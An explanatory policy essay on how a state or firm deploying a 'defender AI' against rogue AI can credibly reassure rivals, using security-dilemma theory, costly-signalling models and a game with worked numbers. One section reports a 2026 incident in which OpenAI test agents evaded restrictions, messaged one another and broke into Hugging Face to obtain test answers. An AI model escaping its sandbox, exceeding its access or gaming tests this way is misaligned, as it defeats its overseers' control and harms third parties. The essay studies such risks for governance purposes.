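# How a state or firm that deploys a defender AI can convince rivals it is not a threat

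## What a defender AI is and why a rival may fear it

A defender AI is an AI system that its owner has authorised to detect, contain or disable a rogue AI, possibly on computer networks the owner does not control. A rogue AI is one acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. The deployer is the state or firm that deploys the defender AI, and a rival is any state or firm that would suffer if the deployer used the defender AI against it.

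A deployer that wants only protection from rogue AI may still have trouble convincing a rival of that. A frightened rival may build its own system with looser safeguards, or take preventive action, meaning sabotage or attack before the deployer grows too strong. Few people have written about defender AI specifically. Most of the useful theory comes from international relations, where scholars have long asked how one armed state can show another that it does not plan to attack. Applying their results to software takes some care.

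### Proposals so far

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread, or soon will, across the world's computers and is about to cause a catastrophe. He compares three possible US responses: detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, trying to shut down the internet, and releasing AI tools against the rogue AI.

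The AI tools come in two designs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power to leave less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would spread to the machines the rogue AI had infected and remove it. Both would need advanced offensive cyber capabilities to break into systems and stay there. Hunter/killer AI must also be able to beat an opponent that adapts, while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that these two requirements may be incompatible, because the limits that keep the tool under control could make it lose. But the tool could draw on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge computing power from machines it had broken into. Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative and warns that they could become a second problem.

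He chose options that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, because a crisis leaves little time for negotiation. But a weapon that can be used without anyone else's consent would worry foreign governments. He also treats a built-in off switch for digital vermin as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. A rival would badly want that switch, so at least one feature that would reassure a rival could also weaken the defence.

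Vermeer discusses a rival's reaction only for the nuclear option. Without communication between states and credible signals of intent, he writes, such an action would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. The same problem seems to apply to AI tools, though with lower stakes, because a government that found hunter/killer AI inside its networks would see an intrusion and have to guess its purpose.

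Firms already build similar but more limited tools for use on their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes AI monitors that flag dangerous behaviour by other AI systems, and OpenAI's aim of shutting down the worst cases without human involvement.

### The July 2026 intrusion

Until recently the rogue AI in such proposals was hypothetical. In July 2026 AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole operation to an autonomous AI agent system and said the company had detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. The disclosure did not name the agents' owner, but five days later OpenAI announced that they were its own.

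According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking internal cybersecurity tests under reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. They got around both restrictions, left each other messages and searched outside companies' systems for help with their tests. No human told them to do this. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, citing an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

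This was a rogue AI by the definition above, although a narrow one. The agents were after test answers, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The episode matters for defender AI mostly because of its timing. The agents had begun leaving each other notes by 12 May. They entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and within about a day had administrator-level access to several groups of machines there. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to work as fast as the agents, which in practice means that other software must do much of the monitoring and some of the work of stopping them.

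The agents also crossed from OpenAI's systems to Hugging Face's. OpenAI could stop them on its own systems, but only Hugging Face had the right to act on its servers. A deployer that wants to pursue copies of a rogue AI wherever they go will constantly reach systems that belong to others, and must either ask permission or enter without it.

The episode is weaker evidence for the second, more alarming kind of defender AI. Hugging Face responded on its own network with its own tools. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, better internal defences would have been enough in this case. The argument for reaching into other people's networks depends on a future rogue AI being harder to contain, or on its owner being unable or unwilling to contain it.

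For the five days between the two announcements, the public knew that an AI system had attacked a company but not whose system it was. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It lists proper attribution as a key need in shaping the international response. Defender AI would make attribution even harder. Someone who finds unfamiliar AI software in a network could be looking at a rogue AI, another country's defender AI hunting it, or a deliberate attack that the attacker will later describe as a hunt.

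### One system, two deployers

Suppose a defender AI watches its owner's networks for copies of a rogue AI. When it finds one, it revokes the passwords and cuts off the computing power that the copy depends on, halts the copy, and saves a record for investigators. If its owner separately authorises it, it also enters machines abroad and does the same there, without waiting for each operator to agree.

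In one version, a state's security agency deploys this system, and the rival is another state with its own advanced AI programme. The rival fears that a hunt for rogue AI could be a pretext or cover for disabling its military networks or the data centres that run its AI.

The deployer may instead be a firm, such as a large AI developer that also rents out computing power, and the rival a competing developer. The rival may fear that the firm will label the rival's product a rogue AI and shut it down, or copy its secrets while inside its systems. A competing firm has more legal protection than a state does, because breaking into another company's servers is a crime in most countries and a court can award damages, while no court has comparable power to enforce its judgments between two hostile states.

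In both versions the rival cannot see the thing it most needs to know, which is the deployer's type. A benign deployer would use the system only against rogue AI. A hostile one would use it against the rival as well. (A benign deployer's system could still do harm by mistake, for instance by misidentifying the rival's legitimate software. That danger is real, but proof of good intentions does nothing to reduce it.)

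A system's capabilities don't show whether it is meant for defence or attack, because a system able to disable a rogue AI can also attack a rival. Finding hidden software on a stranger's computer, getting past that computer's defences and stopping what runs there are the same operations whether the target is a rogue AI or a rival's power grid. Hugging Face's staff ran into a version of this problem when responding to the July attack. They first tried to analyse it with a leading American model, but the model's built-in restrictions blocked the work, so they turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face complained that models with such restrictions "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". A human inspector with time and access might do better than these commercial filters, but a rival watching from outside would have far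 less information than the filters had.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the classic account of this kind of fear. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer also make its neighbours less safe. The neighbours respond in kind, and everyone can end up in more danger than before, even if nobody wanted a war.

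Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell the means of attack from the means of defence. Where it is easier to destroy the other side's forces than to protect one's own, even a peaceful state has reason to strike first, because it may lose everything if it waits. Where the means of attack and defence are distinguishable, a state's choice of weapons gives evidence of its plans. Fortresses cannot be used to invade a neighbour, so a state that builds them reveals much more about its plans than a state that builds tanks.

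Jervis combined the two variables into four situations. The dilemma is worst where attack has the advantage and nobody can tell it from defence, because peaceful states then arm just as aggressors do, and all of them have reason to hurry. Where defence has the advantage but looks like attack, the dilemma remains, though each side can usually make itself secure without leaving the other exposed. Where attack has the advantage but looks different from defence, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they build, and an aggressor's purchases give some warning. The safest situation is where defence has the advantage and is easy to recognise.

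Jervis wrote about armies and missiles, so placing a defender AI among his four situations takes some guesswork. The version confined to its owner's networks looks defensive, like a fortress, but its deployer could lift the software restriction in an afternoon, whereas a fortress can't be turned into an offensive weapon that quickly. The version with authority to act abroad does not look defensive at all.

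Whether attack or defence has the advantage is less clear. The agents' quick progress through Hugging Face's systems in July suggests that attack does, but one incident at one company is weak evidence. What matters to a rival is how the defender AI would fare against the rival's networks, not against a rogue AI. Vermeer's observation about data centres suggests the rival would be at a disadvantage, because a system with enough computing power to overwhelm a rogue AI could use the same power in an attack. A defender AI authorised to act abroad may well belong in Jervis's worst situation, and a rival could reasonably assume that it does.

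### Why a promise proves little

A deployer's promise to use the system only against rogue AI does not show rivals that the deployer is benign, because a hostile deployer can make the same promise just as easily. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk because it requires no sacrifice and does not bind the speaker.

Suppose the rival believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the deployer is hostile. Every benign deployer would make the promise, and so would every hostile one, since a rival that relaxes is easier to attack. Hearing the promise should therefore leave the rival's estimate at 30 per cent. If only half of hostile deployers were willing to make the promise, hearing it would lower the estimate to about 18 per cent (0.15 divided by 0.85). If none were willing, the estimate would fall to zero. The change in the estimate depends on how much less willing hostile deployers are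 than benign ones to make the promise, not on how it is worded.

Refusing to promise, on the other hand, would look terrible, which is one more reason for every deployer to do it.

People still give some credit to words alone. In experiments that the political scientist Kai Quek ran on threats between imaginary countries, 54 per cent of respondents found a costless threat credible. Quek (2020) notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that between 51 and 56 per cent of players in his earlier games gave way to such a threat. People might also give some credit to promises of good behaviour. But a government deciding whether a foreign system could cripple its data centres has more at stake than a survey respondent, and should give such promises less credit.

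### Four ways to pay for credibility

If assurances aren't enough to convince rivals, the deployer can send a costly signal. This is an act whose burden on the sender either gives evidence of what kind of actor it is or changes what it will later want to do. In a 1997 article on signalling in foreign policy, James Fearon distinguished two forms. A state can sink costs by doing something expensive that doesn't change the value of fighting relative to giving way. Or it can tie its hands, which in Fearon's setting means making itself worse off if it backs down from a challenge, but no worse off if nobody challenges it.

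Quek observed that these two forms differ in both timing and condition. Sunk costs fall due immediately, whatever the sender does next, while tied-hands costs fall due later and depend on what the sender does. Treating timing and condition separately gives four combinations, and Quek named the other two instalment costs and reducible costs. The table uses the same promise throughout, that the defender AI will not enter the rival's networks without consent.

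| Mechanism | What the deployer pays | If a state is the deployer | If a firm is the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (Fearon) | A price at once, whatever it does later | It pays a foreign laboratory to examine the system before launch and cannot recover the fee | It pays for the competitor's security staff to test the system for a month |
| Tying hands (Fearon) | A price later, only if it breaks its word | It signs a treaty under which it loses a trade concession if the system enters the rival's networks | It signs a contract under which an intrusion costs it a large fixed sum, payable to the competitor |
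| Instalment cost (Quek) | A price in the future, whatever it does | It commits itself to ten yearly payments towards a joint monitoring office | It signs a five-year contract with outside auditors that it cannot cancel |
| Reducible cost (Quek) | A price at once, recovered only if it keeps its word | It places reserves with a neutral bank, which returns them after five years without an intrusion | It places a bond with a third party on the same terms |

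Real signals usually mix these types of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where the cost of building the base is sunk and the cost of running it comes in instalments. Running costs can be large. He puts the upkeep of the weapons at a single NATO base at roughly 260 million dollars a year, compared with 384 million in total for building the special storage at existing airbases. A joint monitoring office for a defender AI would also have a sunk cost to set up and a running cost that comes in instalments.

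Instalments are weaker than sunk costs in one way, because the sender may stop paying them. Quek distinguishes commitments that the sender can abandon from those that it cannot escape, or could escape only at greater expense. A state that pledges ten years of funding for a monitoring office, for example, can cancel in the third year. To reassure rivals much, the pledge would need a penalty for cancelling, which is a form of tying hands.

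Reducible costs are the least intuitive of the four. The bond in the table is the simplest example, but Quek mostly has in mind spending that lowers the cost of carrying out a threat later. A government that has built bomb shelters will suffer less in a war, so its threat to fight is more believable. For a deployer, the counterpart might be heavy spending on the security of its own networks. If it relies on those networks to keep rogue AI out, the spending is useful and a promise to stay within them becomes easier to keep.

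Quek tested all four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at a cost of 2 and 4.27 at a cost of 10. Tied hands and instalments followed the same pattern, with a cost of 2 making the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, though for instalments even the difference between costs of 0 and 10 could have been due to chance. Reducible costs were the only mechanism for which the average rating rose at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

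A deployer could conclude from this that token gestures are wasted unless it can get its money back by behaving well. The ratings are somewhat suspect, however, because they evidently depended partly on how the questionnaire was phrased. A threat that cost nothing was rated 3.11 with the wording for reducible costs and 4.45 with the wording for tied hands. That gap is larger than the 0.46 gain from raising the tied-hands cost from 0 to 10.

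A bigger obstacle to borrowing these results is that Fearon and Quek study signals of resolve, by which a state shows that it would fight. A deployer of defender AI needs to show that it won't attack, which scholars call reassurance. The bluffer in a territorial crisis is a weak state that would back down if challenged, but in reassurance it is a hostile deployer that hopes to be trusted and then attack. A signal exposes that bluffer only if sending it hurts a hostile deployer more than a benign one, and not all four mechanisms meet this condition.

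Quek briefly mentions a variant that is better suited to reassuring a rival than to showing resolve. He calls it an inverse form of reducible costs, meaning spending that makes a threat more expensive to carry out and therefore less believable. He sets it aside because it doesn't help a state that wants others to believe its threats, but it would be very useful to a deployer that wants its rival to doubt it would ever attack. The deployer could, for instance, move some of its own essential services into data centres on the rival's territory, so that crippling the rival's networks would cripple those services too.

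## Deciding whom to reassure, about what, and how far

Moving some of a deployer's essential services into one rival's data centres would give that rival some reason to relax. It would not reassure a second rival, and the deployer's own citizens might well object. So before committing to any signal, a deployer needs to decide who should believe it, which fear it should ease, and how much reassurance is enough.

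### Audiences and their fears

Besides rival governments and firms, the deployer has to consider reassuring its own public, which may distrust the system as much as foreigners do, and its allies, whose networks the system might also enter.

These groups have four main fears. The deployer might attack them deliberately. It might enter their networks during a genuine hunt for a rogue AI and see or break things there. It might lose control of the defender AI, which would then be a rogue AI itself. Or it might mean well today and change its mind later.

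| Fear | Rival government | Rival firm | Own public and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | The deployer disables its military networks and calls it a hunt | The deployer labels its product a rogue AI and shuts it down | The government turns the system on domestic opponents or an ally's industry |
| Intrusion during a hunt | Foreign operators see its secrets and may leave themselves a way back in | A competitor learns its trade secrets | The system reads private data, or a hospital's computers fail during the hunt |
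| Loss of control | The defender AI spreads through its networks and nobody can recall it | The same, and its customers lose service | The same, and probably at home first |
| Change of mind | A new leader inherits the system | New owners, or the firm's government, take over the controls | Emergency powers outlast the emergency |

The public has some reason to fear attack by its own side. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task, would give the few people in control of it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, making a successful coup far more likely. A defender AI would be much less powerful, but a system that can break into computers abroad can also break into computers at home.

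A signal that eases one of these fears can leave another unchanged. Suppose the security agency in the running example invites foreign engineers to test whether its defender AI obeys a shutdown order, and the AI stops within seconds in every trial. The rival has less reason to fear loss of control. But its fear of deliberate attack should stay the same or even grow, however many trials succeed, because a system that obeys every order will also obey an order to attack.

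Reserves left with a neutral bank, by contrast, give the agency a reason not to attack if they are large enough, but they do not restrain software that no longer follows the agency's orders. Confining the system to the agency's own networks would ease the fear of intrusion during a hunt, but only until the agency lifted the restriction.

The deployer also has to decide whose fears to address first. A rival government may be able to sabotage the system. A rival firm mostly can't do that legally, but it could drop safeguards from its own AI to catch up, or urge its government to act. The deployer's public and allies can refuse it money, data centre sites or access to their networks.

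Among rival governments, the most important one to reassure is the most frightened one with the means to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state should expect sabotage of its AI project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable. A deployer that focuses only on its strongest rival could therefore overlook a weaker, more desperate one. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American artificial superintelligence (ASI) project, because Russia has no other way to compete.

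Reassuring a rival can also upset an ally. If the agency promises never to enter the rival's networks, a rogue AI could hide there, and allies that depend on the agency for protection will want to know what the agency would do in that case.

### Firms and their governments

A firm that deploys a defender AI will probably have to reassure foreign governments as well as its competitors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper concentrates on the government, even though private companies build the technology, for three reasons. The government can buy what it needs, as the Pentagon did when it made awards with a $200 million ceiling to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It may also become more closely involved with AI companies. Finally, foreign officials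 may believe that the government and these companies have close ties when they don't. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power.

Delaney makes a similar simplification by treating the United States as a single actor, partly because he expects the government to step in if China attacks American AI projects. He acknowledges that private companies make many of the key decisions.

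In the running example, then, the firm's contract to pay its competitor a large sum after an intrusion does little to reassure the competitor's government. The firm's own government could order the intrusion, or take over the system, and treat the damages as a minor expense. The firm cannot make promises on its government's behalf, so either that government would have to join the undertaking or the firm would have to show that it could not carry out such an order.

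### Brundage's definition of benignness

In an essay that covers both domestic and international uses of AI, Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, offers a checklist for what outsiders need to know. To signal benignness credibly, he writes, is to demonstrate that an AI system, or the organisation developing or deploying it, "is not a significant danger to third parties". Outsiders should be highly confident of four things:

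1. The developer or deployer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or protect its technology so poorly that a thief could steal it and cause one.
2. Its statements about how it assesses and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
3. Its statements about how people use its technology, and about the limits on that use, are complete and accurate.
4. It has no current plan to harm others intentionally, and if that changed, outsiders would see signs of the change early enough to respond.

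This standard is higher than being a benign deployer, which so far has meant only having good intentions. A well-meaning agency with poor security would fail it. Even a rival that fully trusts the agency might worry about who could steal its tools.

The fourth condition requires early warning, which is easier to provide than a permanent guarantee. This could still be hard to arrange for a defender AI, because if operators can lift its limit on foreign operations in an afternoon, the rival gets a few hours' warning at most.

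Nothing on the list clearly rules out a hunt inside a rival's networks if the deployer describes it honestly and does no serious damage. Most governments would want more assurance than that. Brundage also leaves out economic harm, because including it would make the idea too broad to be useful. A competing firm that loses customers to the deployer is harmed, but evidence of benignness could not address that harm.

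He adds that some militaries may choose not to signal that they are benign at all, because they want to look threatening or to keep their freedom of action. A security agency could easily be in this position, since it may want foreign companies with careless safeguards to worry that it will come after any rogue AI they let loose. That worry is hard to separate from the fear the agency is trying to ease.

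### How much reassurance is enough

A deployer can't give a rival complete confidence, but a simple calculation shows that it doesn't need to. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that the deployer will turn the defender AI on it. Let L be the rival's loss if that happens, and C its loss from taking preventive action, including from any retaliation.

If the rival acts now, it loses C. If it waits, it loses L with probability p and nothing with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is pL. It does better to wait as long as pL is no greater than C, or in other words as long as

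p ≤ C/L.

Patell and Guest derive the same condition in a model of a state that is about to gain overwhelming power from AI and whose good intentions may not last. The calculation does not depend on why the rival is uncertain.

With C = 10 and L = 50, the rival holds back as long as it puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent or less. At 15 per cent, its expected loss from waiting is 7.5, which is less than C. At 30 per cent, the expected loss is 15, so it acts.

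Reassurance therefore only has to bring the rival's estimate of the risk below the threshold for sabotage. In the earlier example, the rival's estimate of the chance that the deployer was hostile fell from 30 to about 18 per cent after the deployer made a promise that half of hostile deployers would refuse to make. That drop would be enough to prevent sabotage even if every hostile deployer would eventually attack, though the rival would still see an almost one-in-five chance of attack.

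The calculation assumes that preventive action always works and that the only danger is deliberate attack. If preventive action works only half the time, the rival incurs C but removes only half of the danger, so the threshold doubles to 40 per cent. A rival that feared losing just as much through an accident would add the two probabilities. If it put each at 12 per cent, the total of 24 per cent would exceed the original 20 per cent threshold, and the deployer could bring the total back below it by halving either probability. Sometimes better safety engineering will be a cheaper way to do that than another proof of good intentions.

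C depends on the kind of preventive action. In an invented example, a covert cyberattack with a C of 2 is worthwhile for the rival once the chance that the deployer will attack passes 4 per cent, while a missile strike with a C of 40 is worthwhile only above 80 per cent. A deployer that has done enough to prevent a missile strike may therefore still be far from preventing a cyberattack.

### How close rivals are to acting

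Specialists disagree about how near real governments are to the threshold. They mostly discuss superintelligence and the "decisive strategic advantage" it might bring, which would let one state get its way against all the others. A defender AI is less threatening than superintelligence, so L should be smaller. But disabling one defender AI may also cost less than stopping a whole national AI programme, and the threshold depends on the ratio between L and that cost.

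Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage AI projects that threaten them, and call the result mutual assured AI malfunction. They think a rival faces ruin whether the leading state keeps control of a superintelligence or loses it, so L is enormous. They think C is low because AI projects are easy to attack. Spies could get into most AI companies through a single flaw in a phone or a workplace messaging system, and hackers or insiders could quietly spoil a system's training. Missiles could destroy data centres above ground, and building them underground would take three to five times as long. Their main precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that aimed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. It shows that states will secretly sabotage another state's programme, though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

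In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a state that could block a counter-attack might be tempted to strike first. Some analysts would like a similar understanding that states will not fortify their data centres. By this reasoning, even a defender AI that never leaves its owner's networks could alarm a rival, because it might keep out the rival's saboteurs. The rival would then have an incentive to act before the system was ready.

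In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" and that American assurances would not comfort Russia. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. The threshold suggests another objection, that a rival can distrust a deployer a good deal and still decide that attacking it isn't worthwhile.

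Katzke and Futerman agree that a race for superintelligence could provoke a preventive attack, but they think states could agree to avoid the race. They model it as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and the state left behind gets 0. (Their printed table can be read the other way round, but only this reading fits their argument.)

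With those payoffs, a state should hold back as long as it sees at least one chance in nine that the other will. But the payoffs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for being left behind. If that payoff were −100, which seems closer to the paper's description of being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case, a state would need to be about 93 per cent confident that the other will hold back. The paper's conclusion that states would prefer mutual restraint would still hold, but reassuring each other would be much harder.

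They also assume, rather than show, that superintelligence would bring military dominance and that states are rational and well informed. They take these assumptions from people who want the United States to race, and try to show that racing is unwise even if the assumptions are true. Their most direct evidence about behaviour is other researchers' war game, in which the states that fall behind regularly attack the leader. Its designers partly blame these attacks on the lack of a treaty protecting other states' autonomy, which is some reason to think that commitments could help.

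Burdette and three colleagues at RAND are less worried, and titled their 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Patell and Guest place them at the opposite extreme from Hendrycks and his co-authors. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AI that can match or exceed human abilities. The newsletter Import AI summed up RAND's answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". A deployer that boasts about its defender AI may therefore increase the danger to itself.

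Delaney's estimates fall in between. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The chance of serious Chinese sabotage, whether or not the United States backs down, is 42 per cent on his numbers. These estimates are one researcher's judgements after weighing the published arguments.

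Patell and Guest point out that rivals are likely to be uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use it against them. Suppose a rival of the security agency is 60 per cent sure that a defender AI could cripple its networks, 70 per cent sure that the agency will have such a system, and 40 per cent sure that the agency would then use it that way. The rival would put the chance of attack at 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent, which is under the 20 per cent threshold. If it knew that the system worked and that the agency had it, it would put the chance at 40 per cent. So the agency may find it easier to reassure its rival before the system is known to work than afterwards. Patell and Guest support this with reasoning and a formal model, but they don't measure what any government believes.

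The two sides of this dispute disagree less than they seem to. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect most interference to be espionage and covert sabotage, and think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. Burdette and his colleagues doubt that AI will cause a big war. With the invented numbers above, a rival that puts the chance of attack between 4 and 80 per cent will use hackers but not missiles, which is consistent with both views.

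Preventing war therefore looks realistic for a deployer, but preventing all sabotage does not, because few signals could bring a wary rival's estimate below 4 per cent. The deployer could raise the rival's cost of sabotage by strengthening its own defences, but this might alarm the rival further. It could also reduce L by limiting the damage the defender AI can do. If L fell from 50 to 20, the threshold for sabotage that costs the rival 2 would rise from 4 to 10 per cent, and the threshold for action that costs it 10 would rise from 20 to 50 per cent, even if the rival did not trust the deployer any more.

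## Testing whether a hostile deployer would send the same signal

A rival holds back once it estimates that the chance of attack is below C/L. A deployer can bring the estimate below that threshold by persuading the rival that the deployer is probably benign, or by making an attack unattractive even to a hostile deployer. Many expensive gestures do neither, because a hostile deployer would be willing to make them too.

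The test is whether a hostile deployer, one that wants the rival's trust so that it can attack later, would gain more than it loses by sending the signal. If it would not, the signal is revealing, and a rival that receives it can infer that the deployer is benign. If it would, the next question is whether the deployer would still want to attack after sending the signal. A signal that removes the wish to attack is binding, and it makes the rival safe whether the deployer is hostile or benign. If the deployer would still want to attack, the signal gives the rival no reason to trust it.

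### Separating and pooling

Game theorists make this test precise using equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In a separating equilibrium, the types behave differently, so observers can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, all types behave alike, so their behaviour reveals nothing about type.

Car warranties show how a signal can either reveal the sender's type or reassure without revealing it. Slantchev (2014) points out in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that a maker of reliable cars can offer a ten-year warranty cheaply. A maker of bad cars would have to pay for so many repairs that it offers only two years, so buyers can judge a car by its warranty. If the law made every manufacturer offer ten years, buyers could no longer do this, but they would also have less reason to care, since the manufacturer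 would pay for the repairs. A binding signal reassures a rival in roughly this second way.

### The game

Patell and Guest apply the test in a game with four steps, given here for a deployer and its rival:

1. Chance makes the deployer benign or hostile. The deployer knows which, and the rival knows only the odds.
2. The deployer chooses a signal of size m, which can be zero.
3. The rival sees the signal and either takes preventive action, which ends the game, or waits.
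4. If the rival has waited, the deployer gets its system, then attacks the rival or holds back.

C and L keep their earlier meanings, except that preventive action now also reduces the deployer's payoff by C. L is larger than C. A hostile deployer gains G from attacking, while a benign deployer gains nothing. (Patell and Guest write V_B for L and V_D for G.) Everyone's payoff from peace is zero.

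The rival prefers peace to preventive action, and preventive action to being attacked. A hostile deployer would most like to attack an unsuspecting rival, but it prefers peace to preventive action. A benign deployer only wants to avoid preventive action. Both types therefore want the rival to wait, so a hostile deployer also has reason to send a reassuring signal.

The four kinds of costly signal change the deployer's payoffs in different ways:

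| Signal | If the rival takes preventive action | If the deployer attacks | If the deployer holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | −C − m | G − m | −m |
| Instalment cost | −C | G − m | −m |
| Tying hands | −C | G − m | 0 |
| Reducible cost | −C − m | G − m | 0 |

For a benign deployer, G in the third column is zero. The rival's payoff is −C for preventive action, −L for an attack and 0 for peace, whatever the signal.

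Patell and Guest look for equilibria in which every player makes its best choice at each step and the rival revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. We can illustrate their symbolic results with C = 10 and L = 50 from the earlier example, G = 100, and a rival that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the deployer is hostile. That is above the rival's 20 per cent threshold, so without a signal it would take preventive action.

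### Why spending money proves nothing here

Suppose the deployer can pay a sunk cost m, and the rival will wait if it sees the payment and take preventive action if it does not. A benign deployer ends up with −m if it pays and −10 if it refuses, so it will pay up to 10.

A hostile deployer that pays m to calm the rival can still attack, which leaves it with 100 − m. Refusing leaves it with −10, so it will pay up to 110. A benign deployer will pay at most 10, and a hostile deployer would pay any sum that a benign one would. Only a hostile deployer would pay between 10 and 110, so in this game a rival that saw the agency spend 50 on a gesture of goodwill ought to become more suspicious.

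The result holds even if the payment reassures the rival less. Suppose it only halves the chance of preventive action. That is worth 5 to a benign deployer and 55 to a hostile one. Any reduction in that chance is worth eleven times as much to a hostile deployer, so whenever benign deployers find the payment worthwhile, all the hostile ones do too. The rival's estimate of the chance that the deployer is hostile therefore cannot fall below 30 per cent.

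Patell and Guest prove that the same holds for instalment costs, since the deployer owes them whether or not it attacks. If anything, their game overstates the value of instalments as a signal, because it assumes that a hostile deployer keeps paying after its attack. The agency would probably stop funding a joint monitoring office after crippling the rival's networks, so a hostile deployer would pay less than a benign one.

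### Penalties that stop both types

Tying hands works differently because the deployer incurs a penalty only if it attacks. Suppose the agency accepts a penalty of m for any attack on the rival. A hostile agency then gets 100 − m if it attacks and 0 if it holds back. If m is at least 100, it gains nothing by attacking.

Both types will accept such a penalty. A benign deployer loses nothing, since it never meant to attack. A hostile one loses its chance to attack but avoids preventive action, so it gets 0 instead of −10. Because both accept, the rival still thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the deployer is hostile. But the chance of an attack has fallen to zero, so the rival can safely wait. Patell and Guest show that this pooling equilibrium exists if and only if m is at least as large as G.

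The earlier calculation of how much reassurance is enough used the chance that the deployer will attack, not the chance that it is hostile. The two are easy to confuse when nothing restrains the deployer. A binding signal lowers the chance of attack even if the deployer is hostile, so the rival does not have to determine the deployer's motives.

A smaller penalty does not help in this game, partly because every hostile deployer has the same G. With m = 60, each one accepts, attacks and keeps 40. A real rival would be unsure how much the deployer had to gain. If half of hostile deployers would gain 40 from an attack and half would gain 100, a penalty of 60 would stop the first half. The chance of attack would then fall from 30 to 15 per cent, below the rival's threshold of 20. Since nobody can measure G exactly, a penalty that looks too small to stop the worst deployer may still be worth having.

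A reducible cost, such as a refundable deposit, binds under the same condition but adds a risk for the deployer. In Patell and Guest's version, a deployer that has put up 100 loses both the 100 and C if the rival takes preventive action anyway. If a benign deployer is certain to face preventive action without the deposit, it should therefore pay only if the chance that the rival will act regardless is less than one in eleven. An agreement to return the money if the rival strikes first would remove this risk.

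All of this assumes that someone can collect the penalty from a deployer that has just won. Whether real pledges, laws and escrow arrangements could make that possible is a separate question.

### When a penalty reveals the type

In the basic game, accepting a penalty never shows that a deployer is benign. Patell and Guest find one change that allows it to. In their changed version, a hostile deployer suffers a loss, r, if it has the system and doesn't use it, perhaps because it expects the rival to catch up and become a danger. A benign deployer doesn't have this fear.

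A hostile deployer then has three poor choices. It can accept the penalty and attack, which gives it G − m. It can accept the penalty and hold back, which gives it −r. Or it can refuse and suffer preventive action, which gives it −C. It refuses if the other two are no better, which requires

m ≥ G + C and r ≥ C.

With the numbers from the running example, the penalty m must be at least 110 and the fear of waiting r must be at least 10. If m = 120 and r = 15, a hostile deployer gets −20 by accepting and attacking, −15 by accepting and holding back, and −10 by refusing. It therefore refuses, while the benign deployer accepts, so the rival can tell them apart.

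These conditions are narrow. The hostile deployer must dread a peaceful future so much that it would rather have the rival sabotage its programme now. The benign deployer must not share that dread, or must value it at less than 10. Many well-meaning governments fear their rivals, and one might refuse the penalty for the same reason a hostile government would.

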